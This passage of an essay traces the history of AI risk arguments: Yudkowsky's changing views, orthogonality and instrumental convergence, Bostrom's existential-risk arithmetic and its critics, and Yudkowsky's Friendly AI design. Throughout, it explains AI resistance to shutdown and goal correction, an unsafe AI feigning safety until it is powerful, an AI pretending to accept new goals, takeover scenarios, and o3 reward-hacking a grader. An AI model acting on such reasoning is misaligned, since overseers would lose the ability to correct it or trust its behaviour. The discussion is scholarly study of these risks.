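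The argument wrongly assigns a value of zero to the case where nothing is objectively right or wrong. If *D* is 50 and *p* is 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, which favours building the machine. Now suppose that a machine that found no meaning would kill everyone, and that people would count this as a loss of 20 even if nothing is objectively right or wrong. The total becomes 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−20) = −13, so building the machine is a bad idea. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that he had imagined utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when a utility function only represents preferences.

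### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's doubts began with what "ethical" might mean. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was "still sure that the Powers will be ethical" but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", which efficiency might require. He didn't conclude that anyone should slow down. He wrote that his dedication to the project was fairly unaffected by whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

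By March 2000 Yudkowsky was counting on programmers to choose a machine's goals. In a mailing-list argument about the odds of survival, he wrote that "we win" if people can create a superintelligence with "specifiable stable goals". He put the chance between 10% and 70%, and said that an earlier figure of 30% was "pulled out of the air". To get below 10%, someone would have to be nearly certain either that superintelligences discover hostile goals for themselves or that the goals programmers choose do not last.

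In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls wondering that year whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. This question changed his thinking more than any other. His own premises quickly led him to answer that if nothing is right, then it is not right to respect their preferences either. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. So he decided that the AI needed a fallback morality. To write one in code, he had to think about how a machine would choose its actions if there were no moral truth to guide it.

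At first this was only a contingency plan. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), in a version revised in April 2001, still labels the idea that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical "probably true", and labels whether that meant kindness and love "unknown". Yudkowsky later complained in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he had dropped his plan for an open-source AI project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology weapons to destroy humanity if AI did not come first.

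*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Yudkowsky's final break to late 2002. It came from an unfinished science-fiction story about a physical device that fixes a future event, so that whatever leads up to it has to happen. The device has no mind, but it steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes, as human intelligence and natural selection do. *My Naturalistic Awakening* calls anything of this kind an "optimization process". Yudkowsky could now picture an AI as a mechanism that takes in information, models what each action leads to, ranks the results with a utility function, and acts. With a different utility function, the same mechanism would steer the world towards different outcomes.

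He then realized that his 1997 design, if it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". An AI told to prepare for a purpose it has yet to discover has reason to gather whatever is useful for any purpose, and if no such purpose exists, it never stops gathering.

Yudkowsky said he was unsure of the order and dates of these events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The surviving messages support his account of a slow retreat, though they show that he had doubts as early as 1998. At that time he doubted whether the right thing would include keeping humans alive, but he did not yet think that a superintelligence might understand what is right and be indifferent to it.

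### Goals as a separate part of the design

The argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed in the following years has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting what actions lead to and choosing the ones that best serve a goal.
2. The goal is a separate part of the design, so the same skill can go with almost any goal.
3. For most goals, an agent does better with more energy, matter and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off or changes its goal.
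4. People need some of the same resources and may try to switch the agent off or change it.
5. Therefore a superintelligence whose goal gives no weight to people would probably take what they need to live and prevent them from interfering.

The expected-utility formula, which combines probabilities P and utilities U, shows why the first two premises look natural. A more intelligent agent estimates P more accurately and considers more actions, but neither improvement changes U.

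In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used the second premise to reject both the fear that a superintelligence must rebel and the hope that it must be kind. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that serves humanity with no wish to "liberate" itself, or in one that wants only to make paperclips.

Bostrom also explained why a machine would protect its goal. An agent that wants X judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of becoming an agent that wants Y. Changing would normally lead to less X, so the agent refuses. He saw this as mainly good news, since a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly, but it would make a bad goal just as hard to correct. He limited the argument to a mind with a clearly identified top goal and conceded that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

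Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, extended the reasoning to other means in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. A robot built only to win at chess would resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while unplugged, and it would gain from breaking into other computers to get more processing power. The same year, Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* argued similarly that an AI could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms.

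In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues worried that a superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because being destroyed would keep it from achieving its goal. If so, an AI's good behaviour during testing is poor evidence that its goals are good.

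Bostrom later gave these claims their standard names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He chose the name because he pictured intelligence and goals as axes at right angles. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means.

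The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. It also fits a system with a programmed utility function better than a modern neural network, whose abilities and inclinations develop together in the same trained connections. Bostrom recommended that designers give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, but nobody knows how to do that with a language model. Designers therefore have less control over the goal than he hoped, though this doesn't show that goals improve with intelligence.

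The third premise depends on how much the utility function leaves out. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After making them, it is 99.9% sure that it has counted correctly. Another count would make it 99.99% sure, raising its expected utility by 0.0009. Since nothing else affects its utility, even that gain justifies using any amount of energy. Bostrom made much the same point about limited goals in *Superintelligence*. But if each further count lowered the agent's utility by 0.01, it would stop. So the argument is strong for a machine that values only one thing, but much weaker for one that also puts a modest value on leaving the world alone.

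### Vacuum cleaners, smiles and paperclips

The best-known illustrations of the argument involve different mistakes, and the simplest doesn't require superintelligence. In later editions of their textbook, Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer rewards it for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can earn the most by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. If a room holds 200 grams of dirt and each gram earns a point, a robot that cleans the room once gets 200 points, while one that dumps the dirt and cleans it up again nine times gets 2,000. Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward the result they want, a clean floor, instead of the behaviour they expect to produce it. A less intelligent robot might never find the trick, so in this case more intelligence makes the outcome worse.

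In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness the machines' basic motive. Yudkowsky objected in his 2008 chapter that a superintelligence trained in this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Real smiles and real happiness would occur together during training, so the programmers couldn't tell which of them the machine had learned to value. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a very poor implementation. Yudkowsky answered that by the time the programmers frowned, the tiny smiles would so outnumber their frowns that the frowns would make no difference to the machine.

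The paperclip maximiser seems to have first appeared in print in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He used it to show that a machine could have an arbitrary goal and to illustrate what could follow if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake. The machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people now think they want but that lacks something essential to human flourishing, and the change could not be undone.

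In a 2012 paper, Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. The digits are harmless in themselves, but the danger is in how the machine would get them, because pi has no last digit and more computers will always yield more digits.

Russell and Norvig credit Marvin Minsky with the suggestion that an AI built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might take over the earth's resources to make supercomputers. In a version Yudkowsky used in 2001, the machine consumes the whole solar system, including the people who asked the question. With this goal, the machine could at least stop once it had found a proof.

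### Would it know what people meant?

A common objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted the world full of paperclips. The premise is sound, and Bostrom himself suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what someone meant by a badly worded request.

However, a machine can understand an intention without having it as a goal. If the vacuum robot learns that its owner wants a clean floor, it can better predict when the owner will be annoyed, but it still gets its points for collecting dirt. In the formula, the new knowledge changes P but not U. To benefit from the machine's understanding, its designers must first give it the goal of doing what they meant, and they cannot ask the finished superintelligence how to do that. Yudkowsky's designs for a Friendly AI and Russell's later work are largely attempts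 to build in this goal.

The objection is stronger now than it was in 2008. Language models learn a great deal about human intentions from text before any training in how to behave, so designers can refer to ideas such as "what the user wanted" without defining them. A modern model can easily distinguish a happy person from a microscopic drawing of one. This makes the original smiling-face mistake less likely, but designers still have to get the model to act on the distinction.

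### Would moral truth motivate it?

The other objection is Yudkowsky's own early view that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths that exist, and that anyone who really sees that an action is wrong has some motive not to do it. Philosophers call the second claim moral internalism.

When the economist Bryan Caplan questioned the case for AI risk, Yudkowsky asked him which of its claims he denied. Caplan's reply (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's short version of orthogonality, which includes both "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed with the first, found the rest full of jargon, and assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing. But these two claims differ. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can agree that AIs are not automatically nice. Someone who rejects internalism could still expect AIs to be fairly nice for another reason,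 such as having learned from human writing.

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that his error had been to equate "right" with whatever argument would compel every possible mind. One possible mind is a program that counts the paperclips each action would produce and takes the action with the highest count. A proof that murder is wrong might help it predict what humans will do, but it would still choose the action that produces the most paperclips.

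A defender of internalism can reply that such a program is not fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This does seem irrational, although the man makes no mistake about facts or logic. Perhaps wanting only paperclips is irrational in the same way. Bostrom answered in 2012 that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could have that skill while lacking whatever else full rationality requires, and the skill is what would make it dangerous.

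I find no good reply to this in the early debate. All that remains of the objection is a prediction that the methods people actually use to build intelligent machines will tend to give them decent goals.

### Models that cheat for a higher score

Researchers can now test a version of that forecast on trained models. Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that a grader, usually another program, scores highly. Like the vacuum robot, the model can score highly without achieving the intended result.

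*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by researchers at METR, describes OpenAI's model o3 cheating on tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that instead. When the researchers asked such models about this kind of cheating, the models disavowed it and showed that they knew the user didn't want it. This is direct evidence against the idea that understanding people's intentions is enough to make a machine act on them.

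Cheating on some tasks could be a habit limited to those tasks, and it is very different from seizing resources. The behavior of o3 is closer to Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner example than to Bostrom's paperclip example, because the model pursued the score it was given rather than an arbitrary goal.

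## Existential risk and the case for putting it first

A machine with the wrong goal could do anything from cheating on a programming task to ending human life. Bostrom wanted to distinguish disasters that people could recover from and disasters that they could not. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined the unrecoverable kind, and in a short paper the next year he argued that preventing them should come before almost everything else. He later continued this work at the Future of Humanity Institute.

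### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

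Bostrom counts a disaster as existential only if the damage is permanent. A Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could recover. He also excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it might destroy whole cities. A stable world government that ended all progress for good would be an existential disaster even if it killed nobody. By this measure, he wrote, the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase that critics of the movement's politics have held against him.

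Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He used "posthuman" to describe a civilisation of greatly enhanced beings that people might one day become.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war; a superintelligence that kills everyone |
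| Crunch | Humans survive but never reach a posthuman stage | Civilisation collapses and lacks the resources to rebuild |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends time on anything unproductive |

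Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence in two of the classes. Among the bangs, he ranked it fourth in rough order of probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely. The distinction between the two classes is unclear, because a machine that killed everyone would be an intelligence that originated on Earth, but its takeover would count as existential in either case.

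The definition also depends on a view of what the future should contain. Someone content for humanity to stay as it is would not call a permanent halt to technological progress a disaster. Bostrom admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable.

In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and did not derive it from a calculation. He had a better argument for starting work early, which is that people usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

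### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars give off with nobody there to use it. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people, perhaps as minds running on computers. He estimates how many could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours:

- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second from each star = 10⁵⁵ operations a second
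- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second for each human brain = 10³⁸ people at a time

If each person lives for a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so about 3 × 10²⁸ lives are lost each second, a figure Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, he supposes that each star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans, and the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

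These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. The expected value of the future is roughly:

p × v × (T − d)

Here *p* is the probability of surviving to settle the stars, *v* is the value of each year after that, *T* is how many years the resources last, and *d* is the delay in years. Suppose *T* is a billion years and *p* is 0.75. Raising *p* to 0.76 is then worth a delay of up to about 13 million years, the value of *d* at which 0.76 × (10⁹ − d) = 0.75 × 10⁹. Bostrom's figure for one percentage point is "over 10 million years". By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by only one in a billion. He concluded that for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk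 should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", refers to what is lost by delaying expansion into space. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers mostly use the phrase for what is lost if that expansion never happens.

Bostrom assumed that lives count equally no matter when they occur. He thought his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but ordinary discounting weakens it enormously. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, cutting risk by the same percentage point justifies a delay of only 16 months. However, such a rate is hard to defend for lives rather than money, because one person today would count for as much as 20,000 people a thousand years from now.

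### What Bostrom thought people should do

Bostrom turned the priority into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Since some risk of extinction always remains, every action has the same worst case, and following maximin would mean enjoying the present as if there were no future.

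Maxipok has its own weakness because it treats all okay outcomes as equal. Suppose one policy gives an 80% chance of an okay future worth 100 and another gives an 81% chance of an okay future worth 50. Someone following maxipok would choose the second, although its expected value is 40.5, against 80 for the first. The rule therefore works only if okay futures differ little in value, or if people can improve a mediocre one later. Bostrom suggested it as a way to set priorities and did not claim that it was always valid.

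He also proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a profitable technology, and with self-replicating nanotechnology a single breach could be fatal. But governments and funders could influence the order in which inventions arrive so that, for example, vaccines come before engineered viruses. He accepted that, as a last resort, a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a dangerous technology.

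Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with the other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk and nanotechnology a 10% risk, which falls to 1% with a superintelligence's help. The total risk is then lower if superintelligence is developed first.

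- Superintelligence first: 0.8 × 0.99 = 79% chance of surviving both
- Nanotechnology first: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

But if researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the second order gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and becomes better. Bostrom's 2002 argument for speed left out this possibility, which is the main reason people now give for slowing AI down.

Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many different groups. Bostrom thought a singleton might be the only way to prevent an evolutionary whimper. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that put everything into growth would outcompete those that kept some resources for art or play. If two populations start out equal and grow by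 10% and 9% a year, the slower one makes up 29% of the total after a century and about one part in 9,000 after a millennium. A singleton could tax the faster group to keep the balance, but separate societies could not, because any that refused to join in would outgrow the rest.

A singleton could also make a mistake permanent. Having no rivals would let it protect what people value, but would also leave nobody able to correct it. Bostrom warned that a world government with advanced surveillance might suppress progress forever, and that a small group controlling the first superintelligence might impose its own peculiar values on everyone.

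### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Even a tiny chance of affecting stakes this large seems to outweigh any ordinary good. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Multiplying a cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives by 10⁻⁸ gives 100 million lives.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, replied in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* with the case of a president who learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. This arithmetic puts the expected loss at 10 billion lives, so the president might decide to kill everyone in Germany. Häggström repeats in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

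One can answer that a nuclear attack on Germany would itself create far more than a one-in-a-million risk to humanity. That deals with the example but not the general problem, which Bostrom himself set out, without offering a solution, in his 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging". In it, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the money.

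But if existential risk is anywhere near 25%, concern for people already alive is reason enough to work on it, so his case for taking it seriously does not depend on tiny probabilities. Tiny probabilities do come up in estimates of what a single donation or research paper achieves. When the effect is as small as one in a hundred million, nobody can tell whether the donation or paper lowers the risk or raises it, so multiplying by 10¹⁶ mainly magnifies a guess.

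### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count equally and disputes the calculation. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving one danger does not guarantee a long future, because other dangers follow. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is:

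(1 − r) ÷ r

If the existential risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries. Removing all the risk from this century, but not from later ones, raises this to five. If the risk is 1%, the expectation rises from 99 centuries to 100. So if every century is worth the same, making this one safe is worth one extra century in both cases. Reducing a 20% risk this century to 19% adds only five years, whereas Bostrom's calculation valued a reduction of that size at millions of years. The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more, as they would be if people spread to other stars.

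A high estimate of existential risk seems to make work on reducing it more urgent, but it also implies a shorter expected future, which is less valuable to save. The value of this work is astronomical only if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will then fall to almost nothing and stay there. If the risk drops to one in a million per century after this century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds about a million years to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a drop.

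*Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) adds that calculations like Bostrom's treat the number of people the universe could support as a forecast of how many there will be, even though people may choose to have fewer children.

Bostrom's early papers suggest an answer to the point about later dangers, since he expected superintelligence to reduce other risks and thought a singleton could end dangerous competition. This helps the case for AI safety more than the case for deflecting asteroids, because a friendly superintelligence might make later centuries safe, whereas an asteroid defence leaves all the other dangers in place. But the prospect of millions of years then depends on a hopeful theory about what such a machine would do, and the star counts are not evidence for that theory.

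### If only existing people count

Some philosophers reject the premise that preventing future lives is a loss. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss on the scale of world poverty or disease. He added that some living people might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology. They would have far more to lose from a catastrophe, but also a reason to hurry the technology's development, since they could die of old age waiting for it.

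This remained a side issue in Bostrom's work for two decades. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, includes the point that a person-affecting view favours speed. In an interview that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses, he talked mostly about existential risk, then said it would be a tragedy if people became so worried that they never built advanced AI. Häggström noticed further hints in an October 2025 interview.

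Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes it the main subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

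(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

By this calculation, a 3% chance of 1,400 more years of life is worth slightly more than a certain 40. Few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom also considers models in which extra years gradually lose value and in which waiting makes the launch safer. In most of these, the best delay is between a few months and nine years. He expects safety research to progress fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment.

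He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to bring into the discussion, and that it does not address whether people consent to the gamble. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. In comments on the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or say that he endorses it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a reasonable moral outlook, and so worth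 studying separately. In his introduction to the paper there, he explained that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but had set this aside and might never do it.

A rough version of the missing analysis shows that the best timing depends heavily on whose interests count. Both columns below assume that the risk from AI starts at 50% and declines at the same rate. The middle column uses the simplest of Bostrom's timing formulas. The right-hand column maximises humanity's chance of survival and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential disaster.

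| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best for existing people | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wait 7 years and launch at 10% risk | Wait 21 years and launch at 0.4% risk |
| 2% | Launch immediately at 50% risk | Wait 117 years and launch at 5% risk |

When safety improves slowly, existing people gain little from waiting because most of them would die first, but humanity as a whole can wait. Even the best launch for humanity carries some risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

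## Friendly AI: a machine that treats its goals as uncertain

In his calculations, Bostrom treated the risk from superintelligence as a number that research might lower. Yudkowsky tried to lower it by working out a design. His description of the design began as a short supplement to a paper on building an AI, but it took him eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper, as Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, his announcement to the Extropians' mailing list that April.

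The Singularity Institute published the finished text of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) in June. In it, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by how the machine behaves, not by how it works inside. He was giving up his belief that a superintelligence would discover what is right, but he still thought an objective morality was possible, so he wanted a design that would work whether or not one existed.

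### What the design had to withstand

Yudkowsky wanted to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. A cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, while someone cautiously forecasting the bridge's toll income assumes half the expected traffic. Yudkowsky therefore assumed that an AI might go from modest ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, acquire its own nanotechnology, and hide its thoughts from its makers. He also assumed that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes.

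He therefore rejected every safeguard that depends on confining the AI, limiting its intelligence or having it believe something false, because these would fail as it became more capable. The drawback of planning only for the worst case is that it rules out safeguards that would work for a few years. AI has so far advanced over years rather than hours, so such safeguards can still give researchers useful time.

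Yudkowsky also warned against expecting an AI to have human vices. Resentment and the urge to retaliate depend on complex mental machinery that evolution built over millions of years, yet people who imagine a revolt of the machines usually assume that the machines would resent their orders as slaves do. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, compares expecting this machinery to appear by itself in source code to expecting pepperoni pizzas to grow on palm trees. Kindness would not appear by itself either. Programmers who keep adding prohibitions are therefore guarding against the wrong fault, and the introduction warns that "if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost".

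This argument is strongest for a mind that programmers write from scratch. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which contains plenty of resentment and revenge, so they can pick up these patterns without anyone programming them in.

### Why a machine certain of its goals resists correction

An AI that feels no resentment may still protect its goals, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. Yudkowsky had already made the argument in 2001, with a simple count. Suppose an AI has three goals and the programmers decide to remove one.

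- If the AI blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals, so it expects to meet three out of three.
- If the AI allows the change, its future self will pursue only two, so it expects to meet two out of three.

An AI with absolute goals uses them to judge any proposed change to those goals, so it blocks the change. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of a factory AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists. It would also resist any attempt to make its goals less absolute, so the programmers have to make its goals uncertain before it can stop them.

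Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to start early, while AIs were still primitive. He pointed out that when Lenat first ran Eurisko, the only safeguard was that the program could not improve itself very far. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project seriously considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although they reportedly put the chance at three in a million.

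He noted an exception to the three-goals argument. If programmers threaten to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, it may achieve more by changing them than by refusing. It would do better still to pretend to change them, so he did not recommend making such threats.

AIs have no such difficulty with lesser goals. An AI that heads for a bridge to reach an airport will give up on the bridge when it learns the bridge is closed, because the bridge mattered only as a way to the airport. It even has a reason to listen for such news in advance. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its highest goals the same way, as beliefs that might turn out to be wrong.

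### Three ways to represent "Friendliness"

Yudkowsky called this design *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its stated goals as uncertain hypotheses about what its makers meant, so "Friendliness" refers to something outside the AI's memory. An AI that has recorded the sky as blue can change that record to "green", but the sky stays blue. Yudkowsky distinguished three ways an AI might represent its goal.

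| Form of the goal | What the AI tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Whatever its memory holds under "Friendliness" | It stores something easier there and counts that as success |
| A fixed description | A set of instructions, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes | It defends the instructions even when the programmers find a mistake in them |
| Something external | The real thing that the description approximates | It avoids both failures, but only if it has a sound way to learn about the real thing |

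A label allows *wireheading*, in which an indicator of success replaces success itself. A fixed description prevents this, because a future in which the AI had rewritten its goal would no longer fit the description. But the same stability makes the AI refuse improvements to its goal.

An AI with an external goal can doubt both whether a plan fits its current description of the goal and whether that description is right. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly, ignoring the chance that the description is wrong but the plan is Friendly by luck. In most decisions, doubt about the description lowers every option's score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. It does matter when the AI is considering whether to cut itself off from the people who could correct it.

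Suppose Friendliness might require either X or Y. Yudkowsky gives the AI a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks total less than 0.4. Silencing the programmers would lose the same 0.4. The AI therefore accepts correction as a way to get its goal right, and needs no separate rule to obey.

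### How much a programmer's word counts

For this to work, the AI must treat what the programmers type as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI thinks some action X is 90% likely to be Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, divided by whether X is Friendly and what the programmer says about it.

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
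|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

When the programmer responds, the AI keeps only the worlds in that column and works out what share of them is Friendly or unFriendly.

- "Friendly": 72,000 ÷ (72,000 + 100) = 99.86% likely to be Friendly
- "unFriendly": 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 9) = 99.90% likely to be unFriendly
- Silence: 17,991 ÷ (17,991 + 900) = 95.24% likely to be Friendly

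The programmer's verdict on X nearly settles whether it is Friendly, because the AI believes that the programmer wrongly approves only 1 in 100 unFriendly actions and wrongly condemns only 1 in 10,000 Friendly ones. Silence is slight evidence that X is Friendly, because the programmer comments on about 91% of unFriendly actions but only about 80% of Friendly ones. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence. It would be dangerous if the AI could not tell whether a silent programmer had no objection or was absent.

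The AI's belief that its programmers are reliable comes from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular but argued that it does no harm if they really are reliable. The circularity does limit how far the AI can trust them. Suppose the AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers vastly overrate their own judgement. Nothing they type can then make it more than 99.8% sure of anything, because overconfident programmers would also call themselves trustworthy.

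For the same reason, exaggerating does not help. If programmers claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 prove true, the AI learns to read "99%" as 95%. A deliberate lie would damage the AI's trust far more. An honest mistake about one subject gives the AI little reason to doubt what the programmers say about others, but if they lied about something basic, they may have lied about everything else, including their own trustworthiness.

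Yudkowsky recognised that a superintelligence that could already predict whatever its programmers might say would learn almost nothing from hearing them say it. In the example with X and Y, it would have a 90% chance of choosing correctly without asking, so it would gain nothing by asking. This does no harm if the AI has understood the programmers properly, but if a design flaw leads it to misinterpret what they say, their protests will no longer have any effect. He concluded that external reference semantics was necessary but not enough for an AI that improved itself rapidly.

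### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

He illustrated the problem with four imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The conversations differ in how the designers built the AI.

- With a fixed goal, the AI replies that revising the goal would lead to fewer copies, and starts work.
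- The designers then add a higher goal, which the AI takes to be maximising the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. It abandons the copies and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. When the programmer objects, it answers that they will soon be satisfied with this as well.
- Next, the designers get the AI to see its goals as the product of what a sane programmer wants. It accepts the correction at once, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.
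- Finally, the designers improve its external reference semantics, add some ethical rules, and have it practise on hypothetical mistakes in its own design. The AI reflects that a ten-second delay costs much less than accidentally obliterating the Midwest, and asks what the programmer meant.

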